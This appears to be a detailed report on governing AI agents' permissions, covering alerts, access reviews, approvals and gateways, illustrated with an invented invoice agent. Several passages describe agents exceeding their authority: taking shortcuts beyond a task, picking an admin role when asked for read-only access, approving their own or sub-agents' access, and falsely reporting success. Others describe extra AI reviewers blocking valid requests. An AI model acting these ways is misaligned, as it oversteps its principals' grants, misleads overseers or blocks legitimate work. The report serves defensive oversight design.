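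One method stores a tool's answers to a set of test requests when the tool is approved. Later it sends a secret random selection of the same requests and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much. In an experiment, researchers altered tools and checked each with 32 requests. Where the stored requests could reach the altered behaviour, the method wrongly accepted an altered tool in 0.6% of checks. It accepted all 77 original tools, so it raised no false alarms. Two altered tools passed every time because no stored request triggered the change.

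The method also cannot detect a tool that answers correctly while sending a copy of the data elsewhere. Test requests are carried out like any other, so testing a tool that edits supplier records would edit a record, and the company would need a dummy supplier.

#### A new purpose

Suppose a colleague in procurement rewrites the invoice agent's instructions so that it also posts a weekly ranking of suppliers by price. The agent needs only the permissions Priya approved, which let it read orders, read supplier records and post to the chat channel. Everyone in the channel can now see confidential prices, but comparing the agent's current permissions with the approved ones shows no difference.

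*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, uses the term "privilege drift" for cases where a permission granted for one purpose comes to cover another. The survey found that few works deal with permissions directly. Those works offer ways to grant and check a permission, but almost none to let it expire or to confirm that the authority behind an action was still current. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 incidents, describes a similar failure, in which a grant remains available after its original conditions have changed. It counts 28 incidents in which agents went beyond the original delegation by using access that users had granted earlier.

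Purpose is hard to monitor because it exists mainly in people's heads. The best available proxies are the agent's instructions, the events that start it and the people it serves. If the baseline includes a hash of the instructions, the procurement colleague's edit raises an alert, and Priya can read the new text.

An alert is also needed when the reason for a permission ends. In a scenario from Microsoft's *MCP02*, a team gives a code-checking server permission to change files for one new feature. A year later the team drops the feature but leaves the permission in place, and an attacker who steals a developer's credentials gains that permission. An expiry date on the original grant would have forced someone to review it.

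### Alerts on behaviour

A permission alert reports that an agent has become able to do something, ideally before the agent does it. Companies also need behavioural alerts, which report what an agent did whether or not its permissions changed, because agents can misuse access that passes every baseline check.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, measured this without an attacker. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email, and the agent searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. They built 648 such scenarios, each with an authorised route to the goal and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what the task allowed. Of the 13 models they tested, those that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, most often by collecting too much data early. The model that overstepped least, in 3% of runs,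 completed only 27% of the tasks.

The team put a temptation in every scenario, so these figures do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Some scenarios may also have left agents little choice. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, but people who checked 20 random scenarios judged the authorised route feasible in only 14. The experiment does show that an agent can exceed its task while its permissions stay fixed, and no permission alert would report that.

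Microsoft Entra learns an agent's normal activity and flags departures from it, including access to unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins, and failed attempts to reach something the agent is not authorised to use. These detections all run offline, so they cannot stop the request that triggers them, but a company can set a policy that blocks a flagged agent afterwards. After investigating, an administrator can dismiss the alert, which leaves future detection unchanged, or mark the activity as safe, which trains the system not to flag similar activity. Marking a real problem as safe would therefore suppress later warnings.

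Denials are especially informative when combined with permission changes. On day 20 the system refused the agent's attempt to edit bank details, and shortly afterwards an engineer granted it that right. Either event alone is routine, but a program that searches for new permissions matching recent denials would detect the habit of fixing errors by widening access. Priya's alert could include the email that prompted the agent's attempt.

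Other warning signs appear only across a sequence of actions. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, which a check on the transfer alone cannot reveal. For the invoice agent, a useful rule would flag any payment to an account number that arrived by email and that no clerk has confirmed. Enforcing this rule requires a record of where each piece of data came from.

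*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how much data a monitor needs to recognise an attack. It scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance level. Detectors given only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, reached about 0.64. Detectors also given the content of requests and responses scored above 0.89, and the best reached 0.975. A company that wants good behavioural alerts must therefore give the monitor access to its invoices and supplier records, which makes the monitor a sensitive system.

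Zavrak also found that a common way of testing inflates results. When sessions from the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, a metadata detector's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. A buyer should ask whether a vendor tested its product on tasks it had not been trained on.

### How many alerts will be false?

Comparing current permissions with the baseline finds every addition that the inventory covers. Alerting on all of them would catch nearly everything but overwhelm the sponsors, so companies filter the additions by risk. The filter makes mistakes. A false alarm is an alert about a change that turns out to be harmless.

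Suppose the company now runs several hundred agents, whose permissions change 1,200 times a month. Twelve of the changes are harmful. The filter flags 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones:

- true alerts: 12 × 0.90 = 10.8, or about 11;
- false alerts: 1,188 × 0.05 = 59.4, or about 59.

Sponsors receive about 70 alerts, and only 15% of them concern a harmful change, even though the filter is right about 95% of the time. Harmless changes outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the alerts.

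Pre-approval improves the ratio by removing harmless changes before they reach the filter. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes how security teams can automatically approve policies that meet their standards and inspect the rest more closely. The invented company might pre-approve read access to new folders of purchase orders. Risk scoring lets the company raise the threshold for an immediate alert, which reduces false alarms but misses more harmful changes. The table assumes that pre-approval covers 800 of the 1,200 changes, and that a higher threshold reduces detection to 75% and the false-alarm rate to 1%.

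| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Harmful changes with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 11 | 59 | 15% | 1 |
| Pre-approval, all 800 harmless | 11 | 19 | 36% | 1 |
| Pre-approval, 3 of the 800 harmful | 8 | 20 | 29% | 4 |
| Higher threshold | 9 | 12 | 43% | 3 |
| Higher threshold and harmless pre-approval | 9 | 4 | 70% | 3 |

The best arrangement sends sponsors 13 alerts a month instead of 70, but three harmful changes raise no immediate alert, so the pseudocode includes a weekly list to cover them. The third row shows that a careless pre-approved list lets harmful changes through while looking almost as efficient as a careful one. A company should not pre-approve rights to change data, approve something or weaken logging, however often engineers request them. *MCP02:2025*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, calls for permission increases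 to raise an alert and to have a documented justification and approval. A narrow pre-approved list can meet the justification and approval requirement if each entry records who approved it and why.

Risk scores are an unreliable basis for an alert threshold. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. It is therefore safer to use scores to prioritize alerts for review than to leave low-scoring alerts unread.

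No one appears to have published a measurement of false alarms from permission-drift alerts on deployed agents. The nearest evidence comes from related problems. *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) inferred policy changes from access logs in five real systems that did not involve AI agents. The tool detected 86% to 100% of changes, and on average 89% of its reports were correct, but a report counted as correct even if the change was harmless.

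*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives figures for a detector of a different fault, in which an agent reports success on a task it has not completed. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of these failures, and half of its flags were false. This means about 7% of runs contained the fault and the detector flagged about 5% of sound runs, close to the invented rate above. If the fault were as rare as harmful changes are in the example, at 12 in 1,200, the same detector would produce about 9 true alerts and 64 false ones. Zavrak cites a much worse result from an earlier system for spotting attacks on agents, which flagged 66.7% of normal data.

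A company can measure its own false-alarm rate by recording how sponsors resolve each alert. Its detection rate is harder to measure, because a random check of 50 changes that raised no alert would probably find no harmful ones. Planting harmful changes works better. Each month, for instance, the company could give a dummy agent the right to edit a dummy supplier's bank details, then record whether an alert arrives, how long it takes and whether anyone responds.

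## How does a periodic review work, and do reviewers catch excess access?

A periodic review is an entitlement review held on a set date, whether or not the agent's permissions have changed. It can find access that the agent no longer needs but that raises no alert because it matches the baseline. The reviewer must make many similar decisions in a row, and the few studies of reviewers show that they leave a good deal of excess access in place.

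### One review from start to finish

Suppose the invented company reviews the invoice agent every 90 days and has no drift alerts. Nobody has questioned the permission that the engineer added on day 20, so the agent can still edit supplier bank details on day 90. The review has seven steps:

1. Select the agents that are due for review.
2. Name a reviewer for each agent.
3. Collect evidence about every permission.
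4. Decide whether to keep, reduce or remove each one.
5. Remove the permissions that the reviewer rejected.
6. Test that the removal worked.
7. Record the result and store the new baseline.

The list of agents comes from the inventory. Priya reviews this agent because she is its sponsor, and Microsoft makes sponsors accountable for access reviews and for deciding whether to keep an agent. An engineer may still have to explain to her what a permission allows.

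The outcome of a review can depend on who does it. *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) examines a quarterly review of employees' access at a large European company. Two employees had left during the previous month. Their manager knew this and rejected their permissions, but a system administrator who had not heard about the departures approved four of their other permissions.

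Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, concluded from interviews that a reviewer has to understand the user, the user's job, the current access and the history of the access policy. For an agent, that means knowing its purpose, when it last used each permission, what harm each permission could allow, and any exceptions someone has already accepted. Priya's list covers all eight of the agent's grants, including the two that company policies block.

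| Grant | Last used | Other evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Day 90 | Every invoice arrives there | Keep |
| Read purchase orders | Day 30 | Another system now matches orders, but the agent checks old ones at year-end | Remove, and restore for the year-end check |
| Read supplier records | Day 90 | The agent compares each invoice with them | Keep |
| Draft payments | Day 90 | Staff approve every draft | Keep |
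| Post to the chat channel | Day 88 | Staff learn of unmatched invoices there | Keep |
| Edit supplier bank details | Day 83 | No approval on file, and outsiders can email the agent | Remove |
| Delete supplier records | Never | Comes from a group; an organisation policy blocks it | Remove |
| Approve payments | Never | Comes from the same group; an explicit denial blocks it | Remove |

If Priya relied only on the dates of last use, she would misjudge the agent's access to bank details, which it edited only a week ago. She also removes the two blocked grants, because they would take effect if someone lifted the policies.

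The engineer deletes two permissions from the agent's role and removes the agent from the group. To test the removal, the engineer recalculates the agent's effective permissions and tries to edit a dummy supplier using the agent's identity. The edit should fail. The engineer also ends any sessions that began before the removal, because their tokens may still carry the old access. Staff then check every account number that the agent changed in the 70 days since day 20.

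AWS recommends keeping timestamped findings and remedies, with a sign-off for each review cycle. Priya's record would contain the evidence, her eight decisions and the reasons for them, the engineer's changes and the test result. The four remaining permissions become version 2 of the baseline.

### When nobody answers or the sponsor has left

Reviewers in the campaign that Groll and colleagues studied left 3,461 of 71,464 decisions (4.8%) unanswered. Groll and colleagues mention illness and technical problems among the usual causes. A company therefore has to decide in advance what happens to access when a reviewer doesn't answer. If access continues by default, a reviewer can keep every permission in place by ignoring the request.

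*Control 2.26* (2026), a practitioner's guide for US financial firms that use Microsoft's products, takes the stricter course for its highest-risk agents and has the system remove their access if the reviewers don't finish in time. A company will want to send reminders first. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues interviewed ten specialists. One had seen reminder emails increase participation, but another said that some colleagues filter them automatically and never look at them. The invented company might remind Priya after one week, contact a co-sponsor after two, and remove the access after three.

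A sponsor who has left the company can't respond to a review. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* warns that sponsors leave without passing on their responsibility unless the company plans for it. Entra automatically transfers sponsorship to the sponsor's manager, but *Control 2.26* points out that this works only if the directory lists the right manager. Even then, the manager may know little about the agent, so the transfer should prompt a review.

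Companies must also decide whether the agent keeps working in the meantime, and *Control 2.26* gives conflicting guidance. Under its setup instructions, administrators should not disable an agent by default when the sponsor leaves, but its table of requirements includes immediate suspension for the highest-risk agents. A compromise would be to suspend only the permissions that change data until the new sponsor confirms them. The invoice agent could then keep reading and checking invoices while staff draft the payments.

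### How Microsoft Entra handles agents' access

Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity service for agents, is now generally available, and *Control 2.26* dates the release to April 2026. The service controls access mainly by making it expire. An administrator creates an access package, which can bundle group memberships, permissions to use particular applications, and Entra roles. A sponsor can request a package for an agent, an administrator can assign one directly, and an agent can request one for itself, subject to any approval the package requires.

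As an assignment's end date approaches, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if company policy allows it. The request may start a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access, whereas an ordinary permission lasts until somebody removes it.

Expiry works poorly when a package mixes safe and dangerous permissions. If Priya's package allowed the agent both to read the mailbox and to edit bank details, she would have to extend both permissions to keep invoices being processed. The riskier permission therefore needs its own package and an earlier end date. Expiry also can't remove a permission that an engineer grants directly in the payments system, outside any package.

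Microsoft's other governance features are at different stages of release. The table draws on Microsoft's documentation, *Control 2.26* and two Daily.Entra.News pages, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* and *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*. Daily.Entra.News is a service that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

| Feature | What it does | Status by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and expiring access packages | Name a responsible person and end access on a set date | Generally available |
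| Sponsor workflows | Email managers and co-sponsors about changes, and transfer sponsorship | Microsoft's page has no preview label; *Control 2.26* called them a preview in May |
| Catalogue access reviews | Let reviewers check a collection of resources together | No longer a preview |
| Reviews of whole access packages | Let reviewers approve or deny a package as one item | Preview |
| Lifecycle policies | Require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors | Preview |
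| Default inactivity policy | Notifies owners after 60 idle days, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455 | Preview |

Catalogue reviews are part of Entra's general governance tools, and Microsoft does not list them among its features for agents. *Control 2.26* still tells administrators to set up quarterly access reviews that cover agents. Before relying on such a review, a company should confirm that it includes the agent's permissions. Daily.Entra.News reports that changes made in the 12 hours before a catalogue review starts may not appear in it. When a reviewer denies a whole package, the access ends on the review's closing date. If Priya rejected the bank-details permission on the first day of a three-week review, it would stay active until the review closed unless an engineer removed it sooner.

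The inactivity policy applies to whole identities, so it would never flag an unused permission held by the invoice agent, which works every day. An agent that runs only at year-end would be disabled long before its next job. Sponsors can disable agents themselves, but according to Daily.Entra.News they need an owner or administrator to turn one back on.

### How often should reviews take place?

If unwanted changes occur evenly through a review cycle, they wait half the cycle on average, so a 90-day cycle leaves an unwanted permission in place for an average of 45 days before anyone reviews it. The invoice agent's day-20 change waits 70 days. If the review then stays open for three weeks and removals take effect at the end, the average time to removal is 66 days.

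AWS advises companies to review an agent more often if it has broad permissions, can change live business data or uses tools that make changes. *Control 2.26* requires formal certification every year for agents that serve a team and every quarter for agents that serve the whole enterprise, but none for personal agents. On a team agent, excess access would therefore wait about six months on average for the next review. That would be too long for the invoice agent, which serves a single department but can affect payments. A monthly review would cut the average to 15 days.

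More frequent reviews also mean more work for people whose main job is something else. Baumer and colleagues note that some companies hold quarterly reviews when an annual one would normally be enough, hoping that at least one will get enough participation to pass an audit.

### What studies of reviewers have found

A faster review does not necessarily catch more excess access. Jaferian and colleagues compared their interface, AuthzMap, with two commercial review systems in a study with 340 participants. AuthzMap made people more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved their accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

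Baumer and colleagues measured accuracy more directly. They asked 102 people at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to act as manager of a fictional marketing department. Participants were given a one-page description of what each of the department's three teams did. Each then reviewed the same 160 permissions, half legitimate and half excessive, taking 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per decision.

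The published averages imply that participants removed 76% of the excessive permissions and wrongly removed about one in nine of the legitimate ones. Overall, 82% of their decisions were correct. The paper's measure, balanced accuracy, rose only from 87.2% to 91.2%, but it also counts 232 permissions that nobody held or reviewed.

The researchers also tested whether a preselected answer changed people's decisions. They divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw no preselected answers, one saw "keep" preselected on every item, and one saw "remove" preselected on every item. The researchers then regrouped the same decisions to estimate the effect of preselected answers that were always right or always wrong. The percentages below are calculated from their averages.

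| Preselected answer | Average time | Excessive permissions removed | Legitimate permissions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 75% | 10% |
| Always "keep" | 19 minutes | 74% | 9% |
| Always "remove" | 21 minutes | 80% | 16% |
| Always right (regrouped) | – | 80% | 9% |
| Always wrong (regrouped) | – | 74% | 16% |

Preselection saved time and changed how many permissions people removed, but it did not change overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Even with perfect advice, participants left one in five excessive permissions in place.

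These error rates lengthen the exposure calculated earlier, because a permission that survives one review waits for the next. If a cycle lasts T days and each review has a chance p of removing the permission, then

average exposure = T/2 + T × (1 − p) ÷ p

With a 90-day cycle and a 75% chance of removal at each review, excess access lasts an average of 45 + 30 = 75 days. Monthly reviews would shorten that average as long as each caught more than a third of the excess, so reviewers could be much less careful and still get a better result. The formula assumes that the chance of removal is the same at every review. A reviewer who misunderstands a permission will probably approve it again, which would make the true average longer.

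#### Bulk approval

Two of Baumer's participants left the same preselected answer in place for all 160 items. The six people who finished within six minutes, at about two seconds per decision, were much less accurate than the rest. Among the others, slower reviewers did no better than quicker ones, so a company can use very short review times to find careless work, but a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful.

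Real reviewers seem far more reluctant to remove access than the students were. In the campaign that Groll and colleagues examined, 855 reviewers checked the access of 10,891 employees to 13 systems. They kept 93.9% of the permissions and removed 1.2%. The company was a large telecommunications provider, according to Kern's (2026) dissertation, *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, which includes the study.

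Baumer and colleagues contrast the company's 1.2% removal rate with their ten experts' estimate that 22.8% of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. The comparison is loose, since the experts were not describing this company, and the company's earlier quarterly reviews may already have removed much of the excess. But the students wrongly removed more than 11% of legitimate permissions. If the company's reviewers had removed legitimate permissions at that rate, they would have removed about ten times as many permissions as they did, even if none had been excessive.

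Incentives may explain much of the difference. When a reviewer wrongly removes access, the person affected complains quickly and everyone knows whose decision it was. A wrong approval causes no immediate trouble, and everyone who approved the same access before shares responsibility for it. Priya has similar reasons to approve, because her department depends on the agent's work.

Approval can also become a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% began approving more. Reviewers also generally examined the code less closely as time went on. The paper suggests rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. Code review is a different task, but both remedies would be easy to apply to access reviews.

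Requiring reviewers to write a reason is less promising. One of Baumer's experts required a note for each permission, and a user typed question marks in every box. A company would learn more by planting excessive permissions and counting how many its reviewers reject. It can test its alerts by planting permissions too.

### Automated recommendations and AI-assisted reviews

Review software can show people the riskiest permissions first, recommend an answer, or make the decision itself. The simplest recommendations are based on whether a permission has been used, which would help Priya with purchase orders but not with bank details. Other methods compare a reviewer's decisions with those of colleagues.

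Groll and colleagues built a system that looks for mistaken approvals after a review has ended. It trains a small model on each reviewer's decisions, using attributes of the employees and permissions involved. For each approval, the models of all the other reviewers then vote on whether to keep the access. A model's vote carries more weight if its reviewer has decided many similar cases. The score is

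agreement = weight of the models voting "keep" ÷ weight of all the models

and the system flags any approval that scores below a chosen threshold.

The first version failed because nearly all the decisions in the data were approvals, so the models learned to approve almost everything. The researchers added the weights to correct this. They then tested the system on 34,744 approvals for one large application, with a threshold of 0.6. It flagged 33, and experts at the two partner companies confirmed that 30 were wrong. Some reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided in haste.

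Nine correct flags out of ten is an excellent rate, but the researchers chose a strict threshold and did not measure how many mistakes the system missed. If 1% of the approvals were wrong, there would have been about 347 mistakes, and the system would have found fewer than a tenth of them. The system also needs comparable cases, which a company with hundreds of similar agents could supply, but the invoice agent may be the only one of its kind.

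A system that learns from past approvals may copy the habits it is supposed to correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, warns that repeated clicks on "allow" don't show that a person wants the same decision in future. A recommendation tool should therefore give more weight to approvals with a specific reason or decisions that a second person has checked.

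Language models could also read an agent's stated purpose and judge whether each permission fits it. The closest measured evidence comes from models judging individual requests as an agent makes them. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a sequence of two models approved 586 valid requests and no forbidden ones. Adding a third model reduced the valid approvals to 502. Extra AI reviewers can therefore block legitimate work without improving safety, so a company testing them should count the permissions they wrongly remove as well as the excess permissions they miss.

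### Automatic removal or human judgement?

The evidence on reviewers supports automatic removal fairly strongly. People ignore review requests, approve out of habit and miss excess access even when they have all the information they need. People are also likely to notice wrongly removed access sooner than wrongly kept access. If a system wrongly removes the invoice agent's access to purchase orders, the next task that needs them fails and staff find out. But nobody may notice that a reviewer wrongly left the agent able to edit bank details until a supplier's money is missing.

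However, automation can't supply everything the decision requires. According to AWS, a human reviewer can judge whether unused access will be needed for upcoming work, whether someone expected a recent change, and whether an agent's privileges still suit its business role. A rule based on disuse accounts for none of these. A rule that removed any permission that lacked a recorded approval would at least catch the right to edit bank details, provided the company kept its baselines up to date.

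Wrongly removing access can also lead to new excess access. If an automatic rule stopped the agent from drafting payments on the last night of the month, an engineer might respond by granting too much access, as on day 20.

The choice should therefore depend on how much harm a gap in access would cause and how quickly someone could restore access. The company could automatically remove the right to read purchase orders after giving Priya a week's notice, because an engineer can restore it within minutes. Before removing the right to draft payments, it should ask her, set a deadline and name a deputy in case she doesn't reply. It should remove unapproved rights to change bank details immediately. If the company saves the exact settings of each permission it removes, an engineer can reverse a mistake by restoring only that permission.

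## Who approves new access, and what counts as a justification?

On day 20, an engineer saw an error and gave the invoice agent permission to edit supplier bank details. Nobody asked Priya whether the agent should have it. An approval process requires someone to decide before access is granted, and a justification gives that person claims to check.

### From request to expiry

A request for new access can go through seven steps:

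1. Submit a request that states the task and the access it needs.
2. Compare the request with the company's records, and return it if they conflict.
3. Send it to an approver suited to its risk.
4. Approve, narrow or refuse it, and record the reason.
5. Issue a temporary grant that covers only what the approver accepted.
6. Block any action outside the grant.
7. Remove the access when the grant expires, and test that the removal worked.

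In Microsoft Entra, sponsors are responsible for giving the business justification for an agent's new access. But according to Microsoft, a sponsor cannot use Entra's access packages to get an agent SAP roles, which control access to a widely used family of accounting and business software. If the invented company controls supplier records through such a role, an engineer has to assign it directly. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that direct assignments lack expiry, approval and audit controls, so the company would have to add them itself.

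### What makes a justification testable?

A justification is testable if the approver can check it against facts that the requester doesn't control. "The agent needs this to process invoices" isn't testable, because almost any permission would help with some invoice.

If the engineer had written a request on day 20, it would probably have resembled the weak one below. The strong request comes from a different situation, in which a regional bank is closing and 40 suppliers have moved their accounts elsewhere. Clerks have called each supplier at the phone number already on record and listed the confirmed account numbers. The finance team wants the agent to copy those account numbers into the supplier records.

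| Field | Weak request | Strong request | What the approver can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Process invoices | Copy 40 confirmed account numbers after a bank closure | The closure notice and the clerks' call log |
| Exact action and resource | Edit supplier bank details | Change the account number of each listed supplier once | The list |
| Why existing access fails | Access-denied error | The agent can only read these records, and a clerk would need a day to type the numbers | The agent's baseline |
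| Duration | Not stated | One session of up to two hours | The expiry time on the grant |
| Data affected | Supplier data | 40 account numbers | The number of records the grant covers |
| Possible harm | Low | Money sent to the wrong account | Payments due to those suppliers this week |
| How to undo it | Not stated | The permission ends with the session, and staff can restore a copy of the old records | A trial restoration of one dummy record |

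The weak request would have let the agent act on the email that reached it on day 20, while the strong one would have allowed this only if that supplier was on the clerks' list. An access-denied error shows only that the agent lacks a permission, so the error doesn't justify granting it. In the strong request, the requester also acknowledges that a clerk could do the work in a day, and an approver might reasonably prefer that.

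Comparing the task with the requested access can expose a mismatch even when both look routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the AI company in which someone asked its coding agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked it.

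*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a similar structured record containing the proposed change, the context of the decision, the policies and their versions, the risk, the required strength of approval, and the maximum resulting access. The paper warns that ordinary explanations "may be persuasive but are often unverifiable". The company's software should fill in the policy versions, since a requester might cite an old one.

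### Who should approve?

If Priya had to approve every request, she would have little time to examine the dangerous ones, so the invented company divides requests into three tiers.

| Risk | Example | Approver | Limit on the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Read a new folder of purchase orders | Software, under a rule that Priya accepted in advance | Read-only, for 30 days |
| Moderate | Post to a second internal chat channel | Priya | 90 days, then a new justification |
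| High | Edit supplier bank details | Priya and the owner of the supplier database | One session |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working tiered system, although that system approves individual actions instead of lasting permissions. Claude Code can read and search files without asking. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because version control keeps a history for people to review. Most other actions, such as running commands or using outside services, go to a separate AI model for approval. Reversibility is a useful test for the low tier, but sensitivity matters too, since nobody can undo a disclosure of salary records.

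Parkinson and colleagues propose outer limits for such a scheme. An agent's owner sets an "envelope", the most access the agent can receive without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a "ceiling" of combinations of access that nobody may grant. One suggested ceiling forbids a single session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. The invoice agent breaks that rule because it reads emails from outsiders, sees supplier records and drafts payments. The company would have to split the work between sessions or accept a looser ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested how well the scheme works.

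#### Separation of duties

Separation of duties applies first to the agent's own permissions. Whoever drafts payments should not also control the account numbers on them, so the approvers of the strong request should suspend the agent's permission to draft payments until the session ends and a clerk has checked the new records.

The principle also applies to the people who handle the request. If Priya submits it, she can't also be its independent approver, so a co-sponsor should approve it instead. The engineer who applies the grant should not approve it either. For high-risk requests, the database owner adds knowledge Priya may lack, such as which other systems copy the bank details and how quickly an error would spread.

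#### Emergency access

When the usual approvers are unavailable, emergency access, often called break-glass access, lets an on-call manager grant a permission first and obtain the normal approvals afterwards. The manager might use it if a supplier threatens to stop deliveries that evening unless the company pays its new account, and nobody can reach Priya.

The company might limit such a grant to one hour and alert both usual approvers at once. On the next working day, they would review the grant and everything the agent did with it. The on-call manager must not be the person who asked for the access. Fraudsters often invent urgency, so the emergency procedure should never waive the phone call that confirms a new account number.

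Agents should rarely need the emergency procedure. A clerk who already has access can change one record by hand, which solves the urgent problem without giving the agent new access. If engineers use the emergency procedure every week, the ordinary one is probably too slow.

#### Why an agent must not approve its own access

An agent that approves its own requests has a conflict of interest, because it is trying to finish the task that the missing permission blocks. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents that operate phones respond to permission requests from apps, with no attacker involved. During a calendar task, agents built on four AI models allowed a request in 26 of 32 trials when it appeared to come from the calendar app, but never allowed an otherwise identical request from a music app. Instructions to be more careful reduced unnecessary grants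 in some models, but sometimes led agents to refuse permissions that the task needed.

The same conflict exists when an agent approves access for its sub-agents. If the invoice agent could do this, it could create a helper, approve its request to edit bank details, and have it make the change. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives its parent's instructions as though they came from the user, so its tasks "look fully authorized". Claude Code's automatic mode therefore checks the task when the parent agent delegates it. In the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, a component outside the agent issues every credential, and sub-agents inherit the restrictions of the parent's session.

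### How does an approval limit what the agent can do?

An approval protects the company only if the resulting grant is no broader than the request the approvers read. For the strong request, the company's software could store this record:

```
agent:           invoice agent
session:         2207
action:          change account number
records:         40 suppliers and numbers on list L-9
list hash:       7c41e0...
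maximum changes: 40
policy version:  14
expires:         16:00 today
approved by:     Priya; owner of the supplier database
```

A gateway, a component outside the agent, compares every attempted change with this record. It refuses changes to suppliers who aren't on the list, changes from another session, and changes after 16:00. If the company has adopted version 15 of its policy in the meantime, the gateway sends the request back to the approvers. The hash covers the account numbers as well as the suppliers' names, because otherwise the agent could write a forged number into an approved supplier's record.

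Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, describe a gateway of this kind. It treats the agent's explanation as a set of claims and compares them with facts held on the company's server. For any quantity, such as the number of records, it requires

actual request ≤ agent's claim ≤ authorised limit

If the agent claims 40 changes and submits 41, the first comparison fails. If it claims 60, the second fails. A clear contradiction leads to refusal, while uncertainty or missing evidence sends the request to a person. An agreeable explanation can never widen the agent's access. When a person approves a draft, the gateway must reload the current facts and repeat the checks before anything runs.

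Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and their software allowed none of the 96 that contained a clear contradiction. Since they also wrote the rules, this mainly shows that the software follows those rules. They didn't test the period between a person's approval and the action, when the facts may change.

Time limits still help when a system has no such gateway. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that expire automatically. Expiry limits how long a grant lasts but not what it covers, so a two-hour right to edit every supplier is still much broader than the strong request.

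### Do people read what they approve?

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. Writers on the subject often report that users of one coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and Parkinson and colleagues and *Let the Agent Do It?* both repeat this figure. It comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's account of how it built Claude Code's automatic mode, which doesn't state how many users or prompts the figure covers. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%.

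Neither number proves that users were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one dangerous request on average. To tell these reviewers apart, a company has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the gap is weak evidence about how carefully they look for danger.

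#### Tests with planted requests

Anthropic measured attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This decline is far better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure.

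The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. Its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had asked for. In those cases, it often identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

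People describe themselves as more attentive than the testers were. Of the 107 software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to change or delete something or to gain higher privileges. Requests for lasting access are rarer than command prompts and have larger consequences, so Priya may well do better than the testers. However, none of these studies measured sponsors.

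In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. For example, 65% of those asked let the assistant read recent bank transactions.

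Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call the user hadn't requested but might welcome. The study still gives a company reason to doubt that an "ask" rule provides much protection.

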